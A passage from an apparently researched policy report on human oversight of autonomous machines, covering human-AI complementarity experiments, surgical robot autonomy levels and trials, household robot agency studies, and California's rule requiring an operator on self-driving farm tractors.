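The answer also depends on how authorities check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the vehicle has a stop control and a manual that mentions automation bias. A company could pass that test even if its supervisor was not paying attention. An experiment would stage faults during an ordinary shift and count how many the supervisor noticed in time. John Havens, who led an ethics programme at the engineering body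 IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is people sitting beside a system that works 99 per cent of the time.

This answer is harder to apply to robots with open-ended tasks. "Carry pallets between these bays" defines a task and a space, so an engineer can test whether the vehicle stays within them. "Tidy the warehouse" leaves the robot to decide what counts as rubbish, what it may move and whom it may disturb. Greene asked how anyone could delegate something to such a machine "without delegating everything", since orders to an employee rely on many unstated assumptions. If a maker defined the task as whatever the owner asks for, the rule against going beyond the task would restrict very little. The limits on space, speed and force would still apply, because they do not depend on how the robot interprets its instructions.

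## Experiments on people and machines sharing a task

European law requires makers to let people oversee certain machines, but only experiments can show whether an overseer improves the result. A person and a machine achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. This depends largely on how well the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

### When overruling a machine helps

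Suppose a machine judges 90 of 100 cases correctly and a person judges 80 correctly, as the farm worker checking trees for disease did in the earlier example. This time their errors are independent, so the person does no worse on the cases the machine gets wrong. Both will be right in 72 cases, only the machine in 18, only the person in 8, and neither in 2. The team could therefore judge at most 98 cases correctly, because at least one of them is right in that many.

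Suppose the person has the final say and replaces the machine's answer with their own in 20 of the 100 cases, chosen at random. The machine gets 72 of the other 80 right and the person gets 16 of the 20 right, so the team gets 88 right. That is two fewer than the machine would have got right alone, and the farm has also paid for a worker's attention.

To improve on the machine's score, the person has to overrule it in the right cases. If each question has only two possible answers, the person and the machine disagree in 26 cases, and the machine is right in 18 of them. Overruling the machine gains a correct answer when the person is right and loses one when the person is wrong, so more than half of the person's corrections must be right. Someone who overrules the machine nine times and is right six times raises the score from 90 to 93, while overruling it in all 26 cases lowers the score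 to 80.

Learning which kinds of case the machine often gets wrong is easier than judging each case separately. Suppose 20 of the 100 trees stand in deep shade, where the machine gets 12 right and the worker gets 17. In the open, the machine gets 78 of 80 right and the worker gets 63. Their overall scores are still 90 and 80. If the farm sends the worker to the shaded trees and leaves the rest to the machine, it gets 95 right, and nobody has to overrule the machine. The farm can find out that the machine does worse in shade by testing it beforehand.

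The same arithmetic shows why automation bias is easy to miss. A person who accepts every answer scores 90, which beats the random overruler's 88. The harm from accepting every answer becomes visible only when some errors are much worse than others. Suppose nine of the machine's ten errors each cause one unit of harm and the tenth causes 50, for a total of 59. A person who catches the tenth but adds three ordinary errors reduces the total to 12. On a test that counted only correct answers, this team would still rank below the machine, with 88 cases right instead of 90.

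### What 106 experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers in three databases and kept 74. Each had to report an original experiment with results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effects because many tested several conditions or used several measures.

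The tasks had different scoring systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
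| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone. In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and in creative tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creative tasks is estimated from only 34 effects and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

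The relative ability of the people and the AI made the largest difference. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design and pool of participants for several tasks, and the AI alone was 73 per cent accurate in each. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. One would expect about the same result if people had replaced the AI's answers with their own at random in 22 per cent of cases.

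With images of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI. If their errors and the AI's were independent, the highest accuracy they could have reached together was about 95 per cent, so these participants must have been fairly good at recognising the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, supervisors may be least able to spot a machine's errors when it outperforms them.

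Earlier research found that people often follow an AI's suggestion without looking for more information, but at other times ignore good advice because they dislike automation. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence had no significant effect on the team's performance. This weakens the case for oversight rules that depend on informing the overseer.

The average is a poor guide to any single task, because almost all the variation in results came from differences between the experiments rather than from chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, chance helps decide which one looks better, and that inflates the score the team has to beat. Tests for publication bias found none in the main result, but they did find signs of it in the comparison with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 is probably too high.

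Most of this evidence concerns software, not robots. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Someone supervising a moving robot usually has less time to decide, and cannot undo a movement that has already hurt somebody. The experiments also predate current AI systems. If the pattern holds, better AI will make complementarity rarer wherever a person checks a complete answer, because the AI will outperform the person at more tasks.

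### Dividing the task instead of checking it

Vaccaro and colleagues think many of the decision experiments divided the work poorly, because the person and the AI each worked out a whole answer when the AI could have done only the parts it was clearly better at. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87.

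Robotics researchers have tried sharing tasks between people and newer systems, especially in surgery. The 2025 review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* describes a simulation in which people with game controllers shared an operation with software that had learned by trial and error. The mixed teams succeeded every time. They had fewer collisions when the people controlled the grippers and the software controlled the cautery, a tool that cuts or seals tissue with heat.

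In *SurgAM* (2026), expert surgeons used remote control to expose blood vessels in a model of a prostate, and a robot then clipped the vessels by itself, succeeding in 49 of 50 trials. This shows that a surgeon can hand over one part of an operation and keep the rest, at least on a model that does not bleed. The pair's high success rate does not establish complementarity, which would require separate results for the surgeon and the robot on the same task.

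### Autonomy levels for surgical robots

Surgeons and regulators use scales of autonomy to describe such divisions. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-level scale to classify the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. The descriptions below of the top two levels follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review that uses the same scale.

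| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves instruments under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions in a specific task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
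| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

Some scales add a level 0 for no autonomy. The widely used da Vinci robot is highly capable, with fine instruments that work through small incisions, but it is at level 1 because the surgeon directs every movement. The three robots at level 3 shape bone for knee and hip implants, take prostate biopsies, and extract hair follicles for transplants. For every robot at level 2 or 3, a surgeon reviews the automated plan or action and decides whether to go ahead.

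Specialists disagree about which level some machines belong to. Lee and colleagues put the bone-shaping robot at level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, puts robots of this kind at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea. Giving the robot a single number is a problem, as it was for the orchard sprayer. Its autonomy in deciding is low because a surgeon approves the plan, but its autonomy in acting is high because it removes the bone by itself. Whether any level 4 machine is in use depends on which kind of autonomy the scale emphasises.

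The total has grown since 2023. The FDA has now authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still used Lee and colleagues' count for the breakdown by level.

The manufacturer and the surgeon choose a surgical robot's level of autonomy, but the manufacturer needs FDA clearance before selling it. This permit system was designed for surgeon-controlled machines. The FDA treated all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices and cleared 44 of them as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Only 19 came with clinical test data, including all three with level 3 autonomy.

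Lee and colleagues warn that robots could become much more autonomous without matching tests if they change in small steps, with each version treated as equivalent to the last. Regulators could instead class robots at levels 4 and 5 as high-risk and require the FDA's strictest form of approval. This would produce better evidence of safety but cost more, which could shut out small companies and leave specialties with few patients neglected. The FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026). On 2 December it opened a two-day workshop on weighing the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remote functions (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026).

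### Eight gallbladders

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere have given a da Vinci a much higher autonomy level, mainly by changing its software. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their system on part of a gallbladder removal. The robot had to complete a sequence of 17 tasks to grasp the gallbladder, place clips on a duct and an artery, and cut both. A year earlier, according to The Robot Report, the group's robot had learned only three basic tasks, including suturing and lifting tissue, which each took a few seconds.

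The robot learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the training data, reports more than 18,000 demonstrations on gallbladders from 34 pigs. According to the project's website, also called *SRT-H* (2025), the demonstrators sometimes put the instruments in a bad position on purpose, for example by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover.

The software has two parts. Every three seconds, a planner uses recent camera images to choose an instruction in ordinary words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A second network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can easily intervene by speaking a correction in place of the planner's. The level of autonomy can therefore change during an operation without changing what the robot can do.

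Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders that it had not seen in training, and it completed every task on all eight. ZME Science reported in *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure on average. Those corrections matter in a long procedure because a robot that succeeded at each of 17 tasks 99 per cent of the time, but could not recover from a failure, would finish only 84 per cent of procedures.

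*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the planner chose the right next task 97 per cent of the time but the right type of correction only 70 per cent of the time. The robot therefore presumably needed more than one attempt at some recoveries. The summary also describes a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, in which the robot moved its instruments less and more smoothly but was nearly 41 per cent slower. For this comparison the researchers altered the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore did not measure the quality of the cuts.

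Describing the robot as working entirely alone is also not quite accurate, because it paused while people loaded new clips and changed its tools, which is normally a nurse's job. One Johns Hopkins researcher told the *Guardian* that the work was "really a full procedure", but the robot did only part of the gallbladder removal, so Kim and colleagues' term, "step-level autonomy", is more accurate.

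A robot that succeeds in eight out of eight attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even one serious failure in a thousand would injure about 700 patients a year. A robot would have to complete about 3,000 operations without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is below one in a thousand.

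### From organs on a bench to living animals

A larger trial on the same kind of gallbladder would still not show whether the robot is ready for clinical use, because an organ outside the body does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and nothing hides it from the camera. The Johns Hopkins researchers tested the robot with red dye in place of blood, but dye changes only how the scene looks, and a surgeon also has to stop real bleeding.

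Researchers have begun to test autonomous surgical robots on live animals. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot joined sections of intestine in four live pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. More recently, in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained software on recordings of surgeons removing the appendix from live rabbits by hand, then let a two-armed robot operate on four other rabbits.

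In three of the four operations on rabbits, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off with an electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, the surgeon had handed over one arm in an awkward position, and a safety limit on the joints stopped the arm before the software could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week without visible complications.

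Yee and colleagues call the arrangement shared autonomy. The surgeon positioned the instruments, checked them before handing control to the robot, and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also pressed a key to tell the robot which of four stages it had reached: approaching with the grasper, lifting, approaching with the cutting tool, or cutting. Current could flow only if five conditions were met at once, including an interlock that the operator controlled.

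One easy judgement from a person, such as this key press, can evidently make a large difference to an otherwise skilled robot. The robot had its own software for recognising the stage from video, but under the camera that the team used with the live rabbits, the software agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time. In earlier simulations, the robot lifted the appendix and closed its cutting tool on the tissue safely in 13 of 16 runs when it was given the correct stage, but in only 4 when it relied on the software's guesses.

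This is good evidence that the team did better than the robot would have done alone, but not that it did better than the surgeon would have. The surgeon had to complete one of the four operations, and would probably have completed all four without the robot. In the machine's favour, the instruments strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where they entered the body that day only while a person was steering them remotely. But this comparison is uneven because the person and the software did different parts of the work.

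The study also shows how tests away from living patients can mislead. Pre-training the software on dead tissue helped when the researchers had few recordings from live animals, but made almost no difference when they had all of them. When they let training change more of the vision network, its predictions came closer to the surgeons' recorded movements, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous strain at the entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent. A regulator who looked only at how well the software imitated the recordings would have preferred the more dangerous version. The study used four rabbits on a single day, so its results have a wide margin of error. Several of the researchers work for Rosota, a company in Seoul.

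### How much control people want at home

Surgical experiments mostly measure whether the operation succeeds. With a household robot, the user's wishes matter more, because the robot works among that person's belongings and family. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people recruited at an American university how much control they wanted. Eighteen were women, and all were aged 18 to 34.

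Participants watched a short video of Stretch, a mobile robot for the home, and then read descriptions of four versions of it. One was fully autonomous and might start chores unasked. Another learned from the user's demonstrations and then acted on its own. A professional the user didn't know steered the third by remote control, and the user steered the fourth. Participants answered six questions about each version, covering topics such as control, predictability and responsibility. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 5 for sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results.

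In a statistical model of the answers, participants' sense of agency scored 3.4 with the robot they steered themselves, 2.5 with the robot they had taught and 1.5 with the fully autonomous robot. With a robot steered by a stranger, the score was about 1.4, no better than with the autonomous one, but it rose to 2.6 if the participant trusted the stranger. The result for the user-taught robot fits Shneiderman's view that high automation and high human control can go together when people exercise the control in advance.

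The description of the user-taught robot also included a controller for taking over whenever the user was dissatisfied. The robot's score may therefore reflect the teaching, the chance to take over, or both, so teaching alone might not produce the same result.

Participants then ranked the four versions for various tasks, six of which the researchers analysed.

- For watering plants and fetching the mail, most preferred the autonomous or the user-taught robot.
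- For feeding a dog and playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often put the user-steered robot first. Some preferred a stranger's control to any autonomous robot, because they wanted a human presence.
- For making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

Participants also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was. But they were imagining robots rather than living with them, and the sample included no older people. Yang and colleagues suggest further work with disabled people, whose views may differ. Someone who cannot easily use a controller may have more agency with a robot that fetches a drink by itself than with one that needs constant steering.

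Users also may not prefer the level of autonomy that performs best. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Collier, Narayan and Admoni in which more autonomy made an assistive robot better at grasping objects but reduced the user's sense of agency. A robot with adjustable autonomy might ease this conflict by acting alone on simple tasks and deferring to the user on risky ones. Yang and colleagues recommend testing such a robot but did not test one themselves.

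In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had participants play people and household robots in virtual reality. They distinguish human leadership, robot leadership and leadership that shifts with the task. Human leadership builds trust but burdens the person with giving constant instructions, while robot leadership can be efficient but weakens the person's sense of control. Shifting leadership could combine the advantages but would complicate communication. Because people played the robots, the study is better evidence of how people would like to share work than of whether a real robot could hand over control safely.

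### Reasons for control that do not depend on performance

Some reasons for keeping a person in control are about performance. The surgeon in the rabbit experiment knew which stage the operation had reached, and a supervisor may catch a rare but disastrous error. These reasons can stop applying as robots improve. If a later robot recognised the stages reliably and caused fewer complications alone than with a surgeon's guidance, requiring the guidance would injure patients. Reasons based on responsibility, consent or agency would still apply, but they support different kinds of control.

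*The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends that every automated function have an accountable supervisor, a plan for handing over control, stated failure modes and rights to override it. With current robots, the surgeon is usually the accountable supervisor and approves the plan. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough at higher autonomy levels. A surgeon who can neither follow the robot's reasoning nor stop it in time would be blamed for a result they could not influence. In that case, responsibility may belong with the manufacturer, whose engineers can change how the robot behaves, and a rule requiring a surgeon at the controls would wrongly assign it to the surgeon.

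A patient who agrees to an operation by a surgeon has not agreed to let software choose where to cut, even if the software has the better record. The hospital still needs that consent when a surgeon is present, so it has to explain what the robot will decide and offer an alternative. A patient who has heard both success rates may refuse the robot or ask for it to work alone. Consent therefore supports a right to choose, which counts against both requiring a human operator even when the patient would waive one and offering only the robot.

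Agency is people's interest in directing their own work and homes. Part of it is measurable, since research cited by Yang and colleagues links a greater sense of control to better health in older adults. It also matters whose decision it is. Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues would let a machine decide how to do a task but not what to do. Anyone who appeals to agency has to specify whose agency is at stake because, as they add, the same software can empower a manager while mechanizing the employees it directs.

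People may give up some of their agency when they wish, as participants did with the plants and the mail. They may also accept a slower or worse result to keep it, as long as they bear the consequences themselves. The case of the child with allergies is harder, because the consequences fall on the child. The parents in that scenario wanted full control because the danger was great, but if the robot were demonstrably better at keeping allergens out of the snack, their preference would put the child at greater risk. Agency would still give the parent a reason to decide whether to use the robot at all, but a much weaker reason to steer it by hand.

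## California's ban on tractors without an operator

In California, a tractor may steer itself among farm workers only if someone is at its controls. Section 3441(b) of the state's workplace safety code requires this operator, though farmers and journalists usually call the rule a ban on driverless tractors. Federal workplace safety rules contain no such requirement, according to Eric Berg's *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (2022).

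The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes the rule, and Cal/OSHA, where Berg is a deputy chief, enforces it. Cal/OSHA can also grant a temporary experimental variance, which lets an employer depart from a rule to test another way of protecting workers. The board therefore spent years waiting for results from a trial it did not control.

### The rule and where it stops

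According to Berg, California began requiring farms to keep an operator at the controls of a moving tractor around 1960. The present wording, from 1977, requires an operator to be "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever a farm machine drives under its own power. The board reviewed the rule in 1985 and kept it.

The farm news service Agri-Pulse reports that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors. Berg adds that people on foot are also in danger, since crews who harvest lettuce or lay irrigation lines walk beside machinery that can crush them. A driver can brake for someone who falls in front of the wheels. But the driver is also the most likely victim of a rollover, so taking the driver off the tractor removes one of the dangers the rule addressed.

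The rule has a narrow exception for machines guided by a furrow. The operator may walk beside the machine if it goes no faster than 2 miles an hour, but must have a good view of its path and of anyone nearby, stay within 10 feet of the controls, and be able to reach them without climbing. Someone supervising eight orchard sprayers from a pickup truck meets almost none of these conditions.

The ban has a much larger gap because Cal/OSHA only has authority over places of employment. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that a field with no employees in it is not a place of employment. In an August 2024 memo, Cal/OSHA said that farms may use driverless vehicles if no workers are in the zone of danger.

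Bonterra Organic Estates, a wine producer near Hopland, has been running six Thorvald robots in its vineyards since 2026. The electric robots weigh about 900 pounds each and move along the rows at night with ultraviolet lamps that damage the DNA of mildew on the vines. Nobody rides on them, but a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, told the newspaper that such night work fits the empty-field reading, which Cal/OSHA had not confirmed. The person controlling the robots is presumably an employee too. The arrangement fits the memo's wording if that person stays out of the robots' way, but a strict inspector could say that the field is not empty.

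### Two petitions and a trial

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, a trade group, petitioned to change the rule. Its proposed wording would have let the operator leave the machine as long as the farm followed the "manufacturers' instructions and guidance", so manufacturers would have written the safety conditions for their own products. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) denied the petition, number 571, on 16 May 2019, after Cal/OSHA reported that there was very little data on the machines' safety.

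Cal/OSHA then spent 19 months negotiating a trial with Monarch Tractor, a Californian company founded in 2018. Monarch made a 40-horsepower electric tractor that could work with or without a driver, using satellite positioning and eight cameras. The variance of 6 August 2021 allowed three of these tractors to work at two vineyards in three stages.

1. A trained operator stayed on the tractor for 500 hours or one year, whichever took longer.
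2. The tractor could work for another 500 hours with nobody on board, while an operator on site watched by video and could stop it. The trial had to cover all four seasons.
3. Work without a driver could continue under the same kind of remote monitoring, with reports to Cal/OSHA every six months.

Monarch could move to the next stage only if there had been no injuries, accidents or close calls. The tractor's top speed was 3.1 miles an hour. It had to warn anyone 16 to 33 feet ahead, start braking when a person was between 7 and 16 feet away, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

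At full speed, the tractor covers the 9 feet between the start of the braking zone and the stopping line in about two seconds. If it failed to brake, the remote operator was supposed to stop it. But the operator's alerts came from the same system that detected people. If the cameras missed a worker lying among the vines, no alert would sound, and the operator would have to be watching the video at that moment to see the worker. In the second stage, the variance required the operator to check the video after every alert and twice an hour.

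In December 2021, before the trial had finished, Monarch submitted petition 596, which asked the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow driverless tractors across the state under similar stages, with each manufacturer certifying its own machines. Cal/OSHA wanted to complete the trial first. The board's staff recommended convening an advisory committee immediately, according to the board's decision. A union, Operating Engineers Local 3, opposed both the petition and the variance. It appealed against the variance, and the dispute ended in a settlement.

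On 16 June 2022 the board refused the petition by 4 votes to 3, according to the meeting transcript, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022). Both labour representatives and the members for occupational safety and occupational health voted to refuse. Both management representatives and the public member voted against refusing. Laura Stock, the member for occupational safety, thought the technology was promising but wanted the trial's data before any committee met. Chris Laszcz-Davis, a management representative, replied that a committee should help decide what data to collect.

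Jake Winters of Monarch pointed out that the timetable was circular. The variance would end only when the board decided on a permanent variance for the two vineyards, when it adopted a new statewide rule, or after five years. If the board waited for the trial to finish before starting on a new rule, other farms would have to wait until August 2026.

### The reversal of 2024 and the four options

Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles in a memo of 30 August 2024. Its new chief, Debra Lee, recommended starting with machines that weigh less than 500 pounds, have less than 20 horsepower and go no faster than 2 miles an hour, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. The trade newsletter Cal-OSHA Reporter said in its *Flash Report* that these conditions were probably impossible to meet.

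Berg defended the proposal when the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board discussed it on 21 November 2024 (*Public Meeting, Public Hearing, and Business Meeting*, 2024). He said small machines could work close to people and produce a lot of data with less chance of a serious injury or death. The speed limit was also meant to keep a robot from setting too fast a pace for a crew, which would raise the risk of heat illness and strain. Joseph Alioto, the board's new chair, worried that the class would cover only machines like lawnmowers and teach the state little about tractors. Nola Kennedy, who had voted for Monarch's petition, preferred to begin in fields with no people. The board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data.

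Manufacturers, growers, unions, farm worker groups, engineers and regulators met three times in 2025. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) noted in June that they agreed on little. Late that year, the board's staff reported four options, which Agri-Pulse describes as follows.

1. Allow only light, low-powered and slow autonomous machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following California's staged permits for driverless cars.
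3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, and require users to report accidents and near misses promptly.
4. Adopt no new rule, and rely on experimental and permanent variances.

Farm groups disliked the first three options. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers predicted that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and asked the state to let the machines work for an interim period while it gathered data. Connie Bowen, an investor, said that young companies raise money on 18-month timelines and would close if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. The fourth option had some industry support, but it would keep a procedure that only one company had ever completed. A second company, Agtonomy, had applied for a variance in January 2025.

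Section 3441(b) remains in force in December 2026. Any amendment needs a formal notice and a public comment period, and the board had issued no notice by the end of August. The Mendocino Voice checked every agenda from January to August and found no item on autonomous equipment. The board can change the rule whenever a majority wants to, but Alioto told the stakeholders in 2025 not to expect a decision soon.

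### How the rule blocks the evidence about it

The board wanted to know how driverless tractors behave among workers, but the rule forbids using them there. Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from Californian farms, but "that data cannot be collected under existing law". Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture* reports that he had also raised the problem at the committee's first meeting.

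The Monarch variance was supposed to break this loop. But when Cal/OSHA staff visited a test on 17 February 2022, they found that workers had been removed from the field. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to find out whether the tractor could avoid workers.

Cal/OSHA's conditions had given Monarch a reason to keep workers away, because a single close call with a worker could stop the company from reaching the next stage. A better trial would have required a minimum number of hours with workers present and treated an honestly reported close call as a result to investigate. Worker advocates might well have opposed that design. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation told the board in 2022 that she was particularly concerned because the variance allowed workers in the field at all. Her objection is hard to dismiss, since a test that can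 reveal a danger to workers has to expose someone to it.

Monarch first reported 590 hours of autonomous work, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. By June 2022 Winters was reporting more than 1,300 hours and 131,758 detections, with no injury or close call. Cal/OSHA was right to call the first dataset too small, because even 1,300 hours without an injury can rule out only rates above one injury in about 430 hours, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. A tractor that worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate would injure four or five people annually.

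The trial was too small to show that serious injuries happen less than once in 100,000 hours. That would take about 300,000 hours without a serious injury, or 50 years for three tractors each working 2,000 hours a year. The detections cannot make up for this, because they leave out the people the cameras missed, who are the ones in danger. They may also count the same person many times.

Still, Miiller's claim is too strong. The rule allows an autonomous tractor to work among people if an operator sits at the controls, as in the first stage of Monarch's trial. A manufacturer could compare what the cameras detected with what the operator saw, and record each time the operator had to brake. It could also run the tractor without an operator in an empty field and place dummies in its path, some lying down, some behind leaves or in dust. Both methods measure how often the tractor fails to detect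 a person, and neither needs a variance.

They leave out how people act around a driverless tractor and how well a remote supervisor responds to trouble. Stavros Vougioukas, who studies agricultural robots at the University of California, Davis, told the board that some dangerous situations appear only after many machines have worked for a long time in varied conditions. He found the variance too restrictive and Monarch's petition too vague. He proposed moving quickly from small trials to larger ones and using the results of each to revise the requirements. Permission would then expand as evidence accumulated, which neither the variance nor the petition provided for.

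### Whether data from elsewhere could substitute

At the 2022 meeting, the manufacturers' association offered records from other machines and places.

| Record | Figures given to the board | Limits as evidence for Californian farms |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar and Komatsu mining trucks | More than 900 trucks and 90 million miles since 1994, with no lost-time injuries caused by the autonomous system | Mines control who enters, and their trucks follow prepared roads |
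| Blue White Robotics farm machines | More than 10,000 hours of "safe operation" | The figure comes from the company's website and does not state how many people were nearby |
| Machines for seeding, spraying and spreading | 18 machines, 8,000 hours and 69,000 acres | These figures count work done, not injuries or near misses |
| Autonomous road trucks | 147 trucks and about 4.1 million miles | Roads have lanes and few people lying or kneeling in the way |

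The mining record is large, and if its miles are comparable with one another, the injury rate is probably below one in 30 million miles. But no amount of driving on haul roads can show whether a camera recognises a grape picker crouching under a vine. Katten drew a similar distinction within farming, between a large tractor alone in a wheat field and one moving among a harvest crew.

Opponents of the petition also relied on distant comparisons. Katten cited a federal report of 130 incidents involving autonomous road vehicles in ten months, and Dave Thomas, the board's chair at the time, mentioned tests in which Teslas ran into things. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*, the head of the federal agency had urged caution in drawing conclusions from that report. If city traffic differs too much from a vineyard for a good safety record to reassure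 the board, the board should also give little weight to a bad one.

The Yuma Valley, just across the state line in Arizona, is a closer match. Steven Fennimore, a plant scientist at Davis, told the board that in winter the valley has the same crops as Salinas and is equally full of workers, and that Arizona does not regulate autonomous farm vehicles. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau says that similar machines already work without a rider in California, in parks and along roadsides, where section 3441(b) does not apply.

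These places could supply much better evidence, but so far they have not. The advisory committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. Allowing the machines will produce a safety record only if someone requires users to report what happens, as the third staff option would. California could begin by asking for reports from its own parks.

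Several board members doubted they would hear about accidents even from the right kind of farm. Dave Harrison, a labour representative, noted that Monarch's trial was on two family-owned farms without a union. He thought workers there, in an industry with many immigrants, would be the least likely to report a danger. Thomas agreed that workers whose employer can fire them at whim will not speak up. In 2024 Harrison said the trial's data had also turned out to be inaccurate, but he did not explain how.

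This distrust is reasonable, and regulators can address it. The variance already gave Cal/OSHA the right to interview workers in private. A future trial could include unionized farms, as Thomas wanted. Safety experts who advised the committee also recommended devices that automatically record near misses, which would not depend on a worker's courage to report them or an employer's honesty.

Monarch's later history gives regulators another reason for caution. On 19 November 2025 the company filed notices that it was laying off 97 workers in Livermore that day, which The Mendocino Voice describes as the loss of its workforce. Dealers had alleged that its tractors could not work autonomously, which Monarch denied. Winters had told the board in 2022 that the tractors passed Cal/OSHA's tests on site, so the allegations should not be taken as established. But they show why a regulator might want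 to test machines itself instead of accepting a manufacturer's certificate, as petition 596 proposed.

Monarch's closure is poor evidence that the rule caused the company to fail. Monarch could still sell tractors in California for use with a driver, and in other states for use without one. The rule may have reduced its sales, but a young manufacturer can fail for many other reasons. The closure did show the weakness of the board's plan, which had made a decision for the whole state depend on one company's trial.

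### Three machines under each proposal

The expected harm from a driverless machine is roughly the chance that a person is in its path, multiplied by the chance that it fails to stop, multiplied by the severity of the injury. Restricting machines to empty fields reduces the chance that someone is in the path, while safety drivers and official approval reduce the chance that the machine fails to stop. The class proposed in 2024 reduces the severity of the injury, since a 9,000-pound tractor and sprayer moving at 3.1 miles an hour has about 43 times the kinetic energy of a 500-pound robot moving at 2 miles an hour.

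The table applies the proposals to the GUSS orchard sprayer, the Thorvald robot and a full-size tractor pulling a sprayer. The tractor's weight is based on The Mendocino Voice's estimate that a Thorvald weighs about a tenth as much as a tractor and spray rig.

| Rule or proposal | GUSS sprayer | Thorvald robot | Full-size tractor and sprayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule, workers nearby | Not without a variance | Not without a variance | Only with an operator at the controls, or a variance |
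| Current rule, empty field | Allowed | Allowed, if the supervisor stays clear | Allowed |
| Class in the 2024 memo | Excluded: the liquid in a full tank weighs about 5,000 lb | Excluded: about 900 lb | Excluded: about 9,000 lb |
| Option 1: small machines only | Excluded under any likely limit | Depends on the limits chosen | Excluded |
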